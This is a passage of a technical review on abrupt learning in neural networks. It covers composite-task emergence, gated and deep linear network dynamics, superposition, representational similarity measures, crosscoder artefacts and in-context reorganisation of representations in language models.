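If composite abilities depend on their components, large language models should also learn the components first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* using published checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "running" and writing a word in capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold,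 80% in the main analysis.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved finding a first letter. In the published example of that component task, the model has to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks start from a single word, so the component may just have been the harder test.

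Completion and restructuring both start from abilities the network already has, so seeing components learned first doesn't distinguish them. The exceptions could be more informative, because a network that really does acquire a composite ability before its components can't have built it from them and must be using something else, such as memorised answers. The 54 cases are also weaker support than they seem, because they include ties, which are likely with only about 20 checkpoints per model. The study did not try to measure how steep the gains were, and could not have done so with so few checkpoints.

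The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but this depended on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given share of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of each composite task from the curves of tasks that evoked similar activity in the model. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.11 when they used all the other tasks and 0.24 when they used only the simple ones. Composite tasks therefore share something that the curves of the simple tasks don't capture. It might be a general ability to chain operations, which would be a good candidate for a missing component, or it might only be that composite tasks are harder.

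### A switch between two routes

In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compared sudden gains in people with those in a network of two inputs and one output. They showed 99 people clouds of moving coloured dots and asked them to learn by trial and error which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of motion determined the right key. Later, without announcement, colour began to predict it as well. Colour was easy to see and motion was often hard to see, so anyone who noticed the new rule improved on the hardest trials. In 49 people this improvement was more abrupt than any change in a control group for whom colour never became useful, and it came after 130 trials on average.

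The network chooses a key according to the sign of

g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

where x_m and x_c are its motion and colour inputs. Each input passes through a weight w and a gate g, and gradient descent adjusts all four numbers a little after every trial. A penalty pushes both gates towards zero, so a gate stays open only if its input reduces the network's errors enough to outweigh the penalty. Of 99 such networks, 46 switched to colour abruptly by the same criterion, after 175 trials on average.

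When colour became useful, the colour gates of all the networks were almost closed, so colour had no effect on their behaviour. But the colour weights averaged 1.2 in the networks that would later switch abruptly and 0.4 in the others. The push that opens the colour gate is proportional to the colour input, the colour weight and the size of the error. The colour input was about 0.22 and the penalty 0.07, so with a weight of 1.2 the push exceeds the penalty whenever the error is larger than about 0.27, but with a weight of 0.4 the error has to be larger than about 0.80. The correct output is always +1 or −1, so errors that large occur mainly when the motion input is nearly useless. Once the gate opens a little, the weight also grows faster, which opens the gate further, and performance jumps. When Löwe and colleagues gave a new set of networks the larger weights, the share that switched abruptly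 rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

The researchers call the larger weights "silent knowledge". This seems too generous, because colour had been random until then and there was nothing to know about it. The weights are better understood as a readiness to learn about colour. They grew out of the random noise that the researchers added to each update, and without that noise no network switched abruptly.

Löwe and colleagues present their network as free of complex mechanisms such as restructuring, but also describe "fast representational restructuring" in simple architectures. Under the working definitions used here, the switch is neither restructuring nor completion. The network had both routes from the start, and control passed from one to the other, as in the example of Luchins's jugs. During the switch the colour gate opened, reaching 0.7 on average by the end, while the motion gate ended at 0.2,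 compared with 0.5 in networks that did not switch. One could call the open gate the missing part, but the gate was always there and its value changed by degrees. The network could not have rearranged its representations either, since it receives colour and motion as two separate numbers and only weights and adds them.

The people and the networks showed the same three signs: a sudden change, a variable delay, and a switch in only about half of them. The networks did this without restructuring anything, so the signs cannot show that the people restructured the problem.

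### Stages in deep linear networks

The jump in these networks depends on two numbers that multiply each other and so speed up each other's growth. The same effect makes deep linear networks learn in stages, and researchers can solve for this learning exactly under certain conditions. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get the hidden layer's activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output. A single matrix could compute any function that this network can.

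Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that the extra layer nevertheless changes how the network learns. In one of their examples, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, breaks the training data down into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. Each mode has a strength s in the data. Let a be the amount of it that the network has learned, which starts near zero and ends at s. Because a is the product of two weights, and each weight grows in proportion to the other,

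τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the pace of learning. Growth is very slow while a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. In a shallow network with a single matrix, the corresponding rule is τ db/dt = s − b, so learning is fastest at the very start.

Take a mode of strength 1 and measure time in units of τ. If the deep network starts with a = 0.001, it has learned 10% of the mode by time 2.4 and 90% by time 4.6. If it starts with a = 0.000001, it reaches those levels at times 5.8 and 8.0. The rise takes 2.2 units in both cases, but the wait before it more than doubles. Saxe and colleagues write that the transition can become arbitrarily sharp, but as with Okawa and colleagues' formula, it is sharp only relative to the wait. The shallow network also takes 2.2 units to get from 10% to 90%, but it starts learning immediately. Both networks learn the same function from the same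 data, but only the deep one appears to learn it suddenly.

The theory also describes the hidden layer exactly. Each mode that the network learns adds one direction to the hidden representation, and every item keeps its position along the directions learned earlier. This resembles completion, but the similarities between items change. Suppose the canary and the salmon both lie at 1 on the direction that separates animals from plants, and nothing yet distinguishes them. The cosine of the angle between them is 1. If the network then learns to separate birds from fish, placing the canary at 0.5 and the salmon at −0.5 on a new direction, the cosine falls to 0.6. A researcher who measured only similarities would conclude that the network had reorganised its representation of animals, but tracking the directions would show that it had only added one.

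Beliefs can also appear and then disappear in this process. Children sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones, and later stop believing them, which looks like a reorganisation of their concepts. Saxe and colleagues found that their network temporarily predicts that a salmon can fly. If the data are symmetrical, the mode for all living things contributes 0.25 to this prediction, the mode separating animals from plants adds another 0.25, and the mode separating birds from fish subtracts 0.5. The prediction rises to 0.5 and later falls to zero, although the network only adds modes. A shallow network never shows this temporary error.

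Results like these led to a more general picture of training as movement between saddle points, where the slope of the error is zero in every direction but the error eventually falls in some of them. Learning slows down near a saddle point and speeds up once the network moves away. In a deep linear network that starts with very small weights, training passes near a series of saddle points, each corresponding to a set of modes already learned, and each escape adds one more mode. For example, if three modes have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the remaining squared error starts at 14 and drops to 5, 1 and finally 0. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports that Arthur Jacot and colleagues named this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and that Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues found something similar in a nonlinear network under restrictions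 on the input data.

These results assume small initial weights and simple data. Under those conditions, a steep drop in the error usually means that the network has gained one direction, which favours completion. In a network with little spare capacity, however, an added direction can disturb existing ones.

### One linking fact that fixes many inferences

Nelli and colleagues found that people who briefly learn how two orderings join can soon compare items across them. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, analysed this kind of gain in linear networks. Such a network assigns each entity a position and each relation a displacement, both lists of numbers. If it learns that a stands in relation r to b, the position of a plus the displacement for r should equal the position of b.

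Rydel showed that a network can fail to make an inference either because it needs more training or because its training facts don't determine the answer. Suppose that relation z always amounts to relation x followed by relation y. If the network learns that x leads from a to b, y from b to c, and z from a to c, the positions cancel out and the relations' displacements must satisfy r_x + r_y = r_z. The facts then determine the rule, though the network may take a long time to learn it. If the only z-facts concern entities that no path of x and y connects, the positions don't cancel, and the network can fit every fact with displacements that break the rule. More training on the same facts does not then determine the answer. After Rydel added one fact that supplied the missing constraint, networks with one, two and three layers answered 77%, 100% and 100% of new questions about z correctly, compared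 with 11%, 3% and 3% without it.

In another experiment, the networks learned two grids of entities connected by the same relations, but the training data fixed the location of only the first grid. Before learning any fact that linked the grids, the networks correctly answered on average no more than one of 80 questions comparing entities across them. After training with one linking fact, they answered between 78 and 80 correctly, while networks without it averaged fewer than one.

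Suppose, for example, that the first grid lies on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the second at 10, 11 and 12, and the relation is a step of 1. All the facts within each grid are correct. The network then learns that one step leads from the last entity of the first grid to the first entity of the second, so the second grid belongs at 3, 4 and 5. All nine comparisons between the grids were wrong by 7, and moving the whole second grid by 7 corrects them.

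Learning the new fact moved existing representations without adding a component, as in Miconi and Kay's network. The gain is therefore restructuring, but a mild form, because the second grid keeps its shape.

One linking fact can allow many inferences, but the networks needed long training to use it. The median time to reach 72 correct answers was about 24,000 epochs with one layer and 2,250 with three. The grid also does not move as a block during training. The error on the linking fact directly affects only the two entities it connects and their relation, so training probably pulls these out of place before the rest can follow. In 468 of 600 linked runs, the network lost at least one of 24 facts it had learned earlier, and it recovered them in all but one of those runs. No run without a link lost any. Rydel's equations predicted the timing well, but only for linear networks and for artificial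 worlds in which relations add up.

### One more feature that moves all the others

Neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features have to share dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model of superposition in 2022, and Chen and colleagues later found exact solutions for several of the feature arrangements where its training can stall.

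Their network is trained to compress six input features into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature has an arrow in the two-dimensional plane. When one feature is fully active, the network's output for any feature is the dot product of that feature's arrow and the active feature's arrow, plus a constant called the bias. Negative outputs become zero.

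With four features, the arrows have length 1, each at right angles to its neighbours, and the bias is zero. The active feature's output is 1. Its neighbours' outputs are 0, because the cosine of 90 degrees is 0. The opposite feature produces −1, which becomes 0. The network therefore reconstructs four features perfectly and ignores the other two, with an average error of 0.111.

With five features, neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. The arrows grow to length 1.17, so the overlap between neighbours is 1.17² × 0.31, or about 0.42. The bias of −0.28 reduces this to 0.14. The active feature's own output is about 1.09. The average error falls to 0.069 because the gain from the fifth feature is larger than the loss from interference.

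If the four old arrows pointed at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the five new ones might point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288. Even if the first arrow stays in place, the other three turn by 18, 36 and 54 degrees and all four become longer, so adding one feature changes every old one.

Chen and colleagues trained networks from starting points close to the four-arrow arrangement to make transitions easier to see. Some networks moved to five arrows, and the loss went through plateaus separated by sudden drops. They never saw a network go from five arrows to six, although six would have lowered the error to 0.048. This may be because such a step is very unlikely during ordinary training.

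The step from four to five is hard to classify as completion or restructuring. As completion requires, there would be no gain without the fifth arrow, and the old features keep roughly the same roles. But the network can't gain by adding the arrow and leaving the others where they are. Suppose it placed a fifth arrow of length 1 halfway between two of the old ones, at 45 degrees to each, with no bias. Whenever the fifth feature was active, its two neighbours would each produce a false output of 0.71, which together would add as much loss as ignoring the fifth feature. The fifth output would also respond falsely to the two neighbours, doubling the total loss. The gain therefore depends on both the added feature and the new arrangement, and the definitions don't determine which of them explains it.

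With a third dimension, a fifth arrow could be added at right angles to the other four without moving any of them. So how much a new component disturbs the existing ones depends partly on how many unused dimensions the network has.

### What a curve can show

In all of these models, performance on the target task stays low for a while and then rises quickly, so the shape of that curve is only weak evidence of the cause. The curves of the component tasks are more useful. In the toy model of superposition, the step to five arrows raises the error on the four old features from zero to about 5% of what it would be if the network ignored them. Rydel's networks temporarily lost earlier facts while the second grid moved, but lost none in the experiment on the rule for z. A drop on component tasks when the target task improves is therefore a reason to suspect that existing representations have moved.

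Performance on the component tasks is still only indirect evidence of whether a network reorganised its representations. In Löwe and colleagues' networks, the route for motion weakened as the route for colour took over, so performance on motion alone could get worse even though the network had not reorganised its representations. Performance can also stay steady when a network replaces a component with a different mechanism that works equally well.

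A finer measure of the target task, such as the score of the right answer, can reveal strengthening, as in the imaginary model that names capitals. But strengthening can also make this score jump, as in the deep linear networks. A single curve may combine several gains, which researchers can sometimes separate by clamping part of the network during training. In grokking, what looks like a late discovery may be the end of a long process that doesn't show up in test accuracy. Curves are useful for deciding when to look inside the network.

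## Changes in feature geometry

A learning curve can show when a gain happened, and researchers can then compare the network's representations at checkpoints before and after it. They give both checkpoints the same inputs and record the activations in one layer. The activations from each checkpoint form a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and each row can be treated as a point in space. Any comparison of the two sets of points needs a rule for which differences count, because the sets can differ greatly without changing what the next layer can do with them, and they can get a nearly perfect similarity score even when one has lost something important.

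### Ways of comparing two sets of activations

The simplest way to compare feature geometry at two checkpoints is to measure the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, then compare the two lists of distances. This method ignores rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole set of representations, because they leave every distance unchanged.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, reduces the comparison to one number. Let X be the table from the earlier checkpoint and Y the table from the later one, after subtracting the average of each column. The usual version, linear CKA, is

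CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY shows how closely one unit at the earlier checkpoint varies with one unit at the later checkpoint. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 if Y is a rotated, reflected or uniformly enlarged copy of X.

*Procrustes alignment* rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

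d²(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖Y − XR‖² over all rotations and reflections R

Researchers usually centre the clouds and scale them to the same size first. The measure then ignores the same changes as CKA.

*Linear prediction* is more permissive. It fits one linear map from the earlier activations to the later ones and another in the opposite direction, then measures how much of the variance each map explains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a related, symmetric method that finds pairs of directions, one in each set of activations, along which the inputs' projections are most strongly correlated.

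| Method | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Distances between inputs | Rotation, reflection, shift |
| CKA, and Procrustes after rescaling | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform enlargement |
| CCA, and linear prediction in both directions | All of these, and any stretching that a linear map can undo |

Researchers disagree about which differences a comparison of representations should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, reports that Maithra Raghu and colleagues wanted to ignore every change that a linear map can undo, because the next layer could undo it too. Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected that such changes affect training. They also pointed out that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, ignoring these changes makes almost any two representations equivalent. For example, a linear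 map can send four inputs at the corners of a triangular pyramid to any four points. Predicting one representation from another with a linear map is therefore little evidence that they are similar, unless there are many more inputs than units or the map also works on inputs it was not fitted to.

### A line that becomes a square

Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line at the earlier checkpoint. The next layer can recover these values with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. By the later checkpoint, the network has learned to respond to B alone. No linear readout of the line could single out B, because B lies between A and C.

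One way to gain this ability is to rearrange the items into a square, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). The second coordinate now singles out B, but a linear readout can no longer recover the old values. Such a readout has the form w₁x + w₂y + c. To give 0 for A and 2 for C, it needs w₁ + c = 0 and −w₁ + c = 2, so c = 1. To give 1 for B and 3 for D, it needs w₂ + c = 1 and −w₂ + c = 3, so c = 2. Since c can't be both, the readout can't give all four values, and the least-squares fit gives 0.5 for both A and B and 2.5 for both C and D.

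Another way is to keep the line and add a feature that A and D have and B and C lack, in a new direction at right angles to the line. If the new feature has strength 4, the items lie at (0, 4), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 4). The readout 1.5 − x − y is now positive for B and negative for the rest. The old readout uses only the first coordinate, so it still gives exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Comparison with the original line | Square | Line plus new feature |
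|---|---|---|
| Distances that changed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| CKA (1 = identical) | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Squared Procrustes distance after rescaling (0 = identical) | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Variance of the new layout predicted from the old | 40% | 24% |
| Variance of the old layout predicted from the new | 80% | 100% |

CKA and Procrustes both give a larger change for the added feature than for the reorganisation, because a strong new feature takes up much of the variance even when it leaves the old arrangement intact. Only predicting the old layout from the new one separates the two cases correctly. The correlations that Becker and colleagues measured in the brain have the same weakness as CKA.

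The example suggests fitting linear readouts at the earlier checkpoint for whatever the component tasks need, then applying them unchanged at the later checkpoint. If they still work, the network has kept its old representation in place and anything new lies in other directions, as completion requires. If they give the right values multiplied by a constant, the old features have been strengthened. If they fail, the next step is to fit new readouts at the later checkpoint and test them on held-out inputs. If the new readouts work, the representation as a whole has rotated, shifted or stretched. The later layers have to adjust, but the old information is still there in linear form. If the new readouts also fail, the items have moved relative to one another in a way that no linear map can undo. This is restructuring if the network can still do the component tasks. Otherwise, it may have lost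 the information.

The criterion has to cover all the relevant items at once. In Rydel's experiment with two grids, each grid kept its shape, so readouts fitted to one grid at a time would have shown nothing unusual. The change appears only when a single readout has to give the positions of both. The criterion also applies only to linear readouts. A later layer that computed angles could still recover the order of the items on the square.

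Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a reason for testing the old and the refitted readouts separately. They study why a network that learns a second task often forgets the first, and describe the damage as the rotation or scaling of the arrows that represent features. An arrow that turns towards others loses capacity, which they define for feature i as

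Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the feature's arrow and the sum runs over all features, including i. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. At 45 degrees to each other, each has 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Later layers can't recover lost capacity. But if the arrows keep their full capacity and have only turned, the later layers are merely reading in the wrong direction, and realigning the readouts repairs the loss.

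In the simplified model that Masip and colleagues analyse, training on a new task doesn't move features that are inactive in it, although weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, can still make them fade. Each training step moves an active feature's arrow only along the direction in which the new task reads the layer, so an old readout at right angles to that direction gives the same value as before. A target task that draws on component tasks will usually keep their features active, so training on it could be expected to move them. Whether that movement disturbs the old readouts depends on how much the new readout overlaps with them and on whether the layer has spare room. The toy model of superposition had none when it went from four arrows to five.

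### Do similarity scores track function?

In real networks, the scores also disagree with one another. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the scores respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. They worked mainly with the language model BERT and first compared copies trained from different random starting weights. Measured by a version of CCA that gives more weight to the important directions, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, as it could distinguish layer 7 of the other copy from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy.

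Ding and colleagues then deleted parts of BERT's last layer, starting with the directions along which the activations varied least. To see what had been lost, they trained a simple classifier on the remainder to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. With the whole layer, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score by more than a change of starting weights did.

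| Score | Share of directions deleted before the score detected it | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

So CCA is too sensitive to a change of starting weights, which hardly affects what the network can do, and CKA can fail to detect the loss of most of what the classifier was using. Over a larger set of 30,480 comparisons, Procrustes was the most consistent of the three. In one group of networks that differed in how well they performed on unfamiliar data, none of the scores predicted the differences better than chance.

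The best defence of the scores is in Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start from the idea that whatever a linear readout can extract from a layer is easily available to the next one. They take a target, which is one number for each input, and find the best linear readout of it from each of the two representations. They then measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree, averaged over many random, uncorrelated targets. If the readouts are penalised for large weights, the result, once normalised, is exactly linear CKA, while penalising large outputs instead gives the average squared correlation in CCA. The scores therefore measure something functional, which is how far the same linear readouts are available from both representations.

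Their analysis also explains what went wrong in the deletion test. Because large weights are penalised, the readouts behind CKA rely on each direction in proportion to its variance, and each direction's contribution to the score grows with the square of its variance. If a layer has one direction with variance 10 and twenty with variance 1, deleting the twenty removes two-thirds of the total variance but lowers CKA only to √(100/120), or 0.91. Plain CCA weights all directions equally, so its average over the original 21 would fall to about 0.05. A low-variance feature can therefore disappear with little effect on CKA, even if a component task depends on it.

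Averaging over random targets is also a problem because a question about a sudden gain concerns particular targets. In the line example, CKA was 0.57 for the square and 0.30 for the added feature. The same procedure with only the target that matters, the values 0 to 3, gives an agreement of 0.89 for the square and 1 for the added feature, which is the right order. Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixing the target may suit comparisons that test a specific hypothesis.

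They also show that if the Procrustes distance is small, the best readouts from the two representations must be similar on average, but similar readouts do not in general imply a small distance. Klabunde and colleagues describe a comparable asymmetry between representations and behaviour. Two networks with different outputs must have different representations in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but two networks with the same outputs can have quite different representations. Activations also do not determine what further training will do. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves that two tasks with identical activations can push the final layer's weights in perpendicular directions. A fall in CKA at the moment of a gain is a reason to look closer, but neither a fall nor a steady value shows whether the network restructured its representations.

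### Following single features through training

A similarity score summarises a whole layer, so it cannot show which features changed. Individual features are harder to identify because a single unit usually responds to several of them. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. But if they trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, the entries in one would not correspond to the entries in another.

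A *crosscoder*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for several checkpoints or models. For each input, it computes a single strength fⱼ for each entry j, but the entry has its own direction, dⱼ, in each model:

earlier activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(earlier) + constant

later activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(later) + constant

An entry that helps to rebuild both activations has a long arrow in each model. If the arrow has shrunk to zero in the earlier model, the natural conclusion is that the feature is new. A common measure of this is

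Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(later)‖ − ‖d(earlier)‖) / max(‖d(later)‖, ‖d(earlier)‖))

which is 1 for an entry found only in the later model, 0 for one found only in the earlier model, and 0.5 when the arrows are equally long.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied the method to checkpoints of three open language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The similarity of its middle-layer activations from one checkpoint to the next also changed sharply over this period. OLMo improved in stages until about 33 billion tokens, when its accuracy mostly levelled off. Its activations kept changing until 3 trillion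 tokens, so representations can change for a long time with little effect on accuracy.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on two or three checkpoints at a time. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and compared this effect across checkpoints. Some features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to fragments of words, such as the ending "-ists", and had lost most of their influence by 286 billion. A detector for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had 2% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. A detector for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. They conclude that the models gradually replaced features tied to particular words or languages with more general ones.

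A general feature that appears as accuracy rises could be the missing component. A word-specific feature that stops mattering could mean that the network replaced one representation with another. But the reported shares are relative, so they do not show how much a feature mattered overall. One detector for the word "man" had 52% of its effect across the three checkpoints at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The network may have stopped using that feature and then returned to it, or the crosscoder may have assigned its role to other entries at the middle checkpoint.

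### Features that only look new

The crosscoder's training objective can make an old feature look new. The original version minimises the error in rebuilding the activations plus a penalty on the total length of the arrows:

penalty = Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(earlier)‖ + ‖dⱼ(later)‖)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this penalty makes features look new when they are not. It compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the version Google trained further for conversation.

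They call the first artefact complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, that f is 1, and that the penalty is 0.6 per unit of arrow length. The best arrow length m minimises the squared error plus the penalty, (strength − m)² + 0.6m. For the chat model this gives 0.7. For the base model, even a very short arrow adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, so the best length is zero. The base model represents the feature at a quarter of the strength, but the crosscoder classifies it as unique to the chat model and so mistakes strengthening for completion.

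The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even if the feature is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the feature with one entry that has an arrow of length 1 in each model. It can also use two entries that are active on the same inputs, one with an arrow of length 1 only in the base model and the other with an arrow of length 1 only in the chat model. The penalty is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

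To detect these errors, they invented a test called latent scaling. It takes the arrow of a supposedly chat-only entry and asks what multiple of it, β, best accounts for the base model's activations:

β(base) = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

where h(base, x) is the base model's activation for input x and the sum runs over inputs. The same calculation on the chat model gives β(chat), and the test uses the ratio β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.25/0.7 for the base model and 1/0.7 for the chat model, and the ratio recovers the true figure of 0.25. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder failed to rebuild and to what it did rebuild shows which artefact is to blame. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the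 part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, while decoupling hides it in other entries.

The original crosscoder classified 3,176 entries as unique to the chat model, but latent scaling showed that most of them were affected by one or both artefacts. Minder and colleagues therefore trained another crosscoder with a method called BatchTopK, which keeps only the entries that contribute most across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed number, instead of penalising the length of the arrows. A weak arrow no longer adds a penalty of its own, and splitting a shared feature in two uses up an extra one of the limited places. Both artefacts nearly vanished. The features that remained specific to the chat model were easier to interpret and included detectors for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the model refuses. The shared features also tended to be strengthened,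 with longer arrows in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues studied further training of a finished model, but the problem should also apply to a sudden gain in the middle of training. Bayazit and colleagues used the criticised kind of penalty, and their measure of effect may not avoid the problem. If the crosscoder has wrongly shrunk an arrow to zero at an early checkpoint, removing that entry there changes nothing, so the feature will appear to start mattering later. Some of the features that seemed to emerge during training may therefore have existed earlier in a weaker form. Applying latent scaling to the earlier checkpoints could check this.

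The improved method can err in the opposite direction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a BatchTopK crosscoder tends to miss the small changes that narrow training produces, such as teaching a model one false fact. Features that both models share appear so often that they take nearly all the available places. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that differ, and add a term to the objective that rewards only those entries for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. They also train on answers written by each model, which makes the differences easier to find. In tests on ten models with deliberately trained behaviours, the method found entries that could produce or suppress the behaviour. Reserving so much of the dictionary for differences may well turn up some that don't matter, so tests like these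 are essential.

Kassem and colleagues also add the recovered direction to the base model's activations and check whether the trained behaviour appears. This kind of steering is a useful test for sudden gains in ability too. If adding a supposedly new direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations produces the ability, the later layers could already use that direction, and the network gained a way of activating it. Steering therefore complements latent scaling, which tests whether the earlier network represented the feature at all.

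### Reorganisation without any change in the weights

A language model's representations can also change while it processes a prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They made a list of words by walking at random between neighbouring positions and recording the word at each one. They then gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, keeping its weights fixed. The model had to continue the list with a word next to the last one on the grid.

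As the list grew, the model's average representations of the words rearranged themselves into a grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring by layer 26. To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of words that are neighbours on the graph:

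E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs i, j

For example, if A, B, C and D form a ring, the energy of the four items is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 on a line and 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 in a square. In Llama, accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast phase began. Larger grids needed a longer list to reach that phase. Park and colleagues suggest that the model can't lay out the graph until it has seen enough links to connect most of it, though they call the analogy loose.

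They also used the days of the week, which the model already represents as a ring in the usual order. When they put the days on a new ring in a scrambled order, the old ring stayed in the two directions with the most variance, and the new one appeared in the next two. The model followed the new order well once it had seen enough of the list. This is an addition by the criterion above, since a readout of the normal order should still work. The result for the unrelated words looks more like restructuring, but the plots show only the two strongest directions. The words' ordinary meanings could remain in weaker directions, and finding out would require testing the old readouts.

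It is also disputed whether the new geometry causes the new ability. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that follows the rule "if B came after A earlier, predict B when A appears again". In a random walk, any word that has followed A is a neighbour of A, so the rule always gives a valid step. Removing these heads substantially reduced the model's performance. The geometry could even be a side effect of the circuit, which includes heads that copy information about the previous word into the current one. Because the previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, each word's average representation over a long list would include some information from its neighbours, and the representations of neighbouring words would move closer together without any further process.

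Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it because the model's accuracy didn't follow the expected curve. With 50 words, a model that could name a word's neighbour after seeing the word once would be right about 64% of the time after 50 words of context and 87% after 100. They also worked out the curve for a model that must see the word twice. Llama matched neither, and instead improved slowly at first and then faster. But the mismatch only rules out a model that copies perfectly once it has seen a word one or two times. An induction circuit whose influence grows with each repetition could produce a different curve.

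More recent results support a mixture of the two mechanisms. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two competing graphs in one list and found that the model represented both layouts at once, in orthogonal directions. Copying late-layer activations from a run on one graph into another run transferred the model's preference for that graph almost completely. Adding the difference between the two graphs' representations also moved the predictions as intended, while control directions of the same length did not. They conclude that the model infers the structure and runs induction circuits in parallel.

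Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how straight a path the activations in Gemma 2 27B follow from one word to the next. On a six-by-six grid, the path straightened as the context grew, and its average straightness was almost perfectly correlated with the scores that the model gave to valid neighbours (r = 0.99 over five context lengths). Showing the model the test walk earlier in the list made almost no difference, which they take as evidence that it wasn't only copying. This evidence is weak because the copying circuit needs only pairs of words. The grid has 120 possible steps, and a list of 1,024 words contains each of them about eight times on average, so one more occurrence would add little. When the model instead learned from a few question-and-answer examples, straightness did not track its performance,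 so a change in geometry can accompany one kind of learning but not another.

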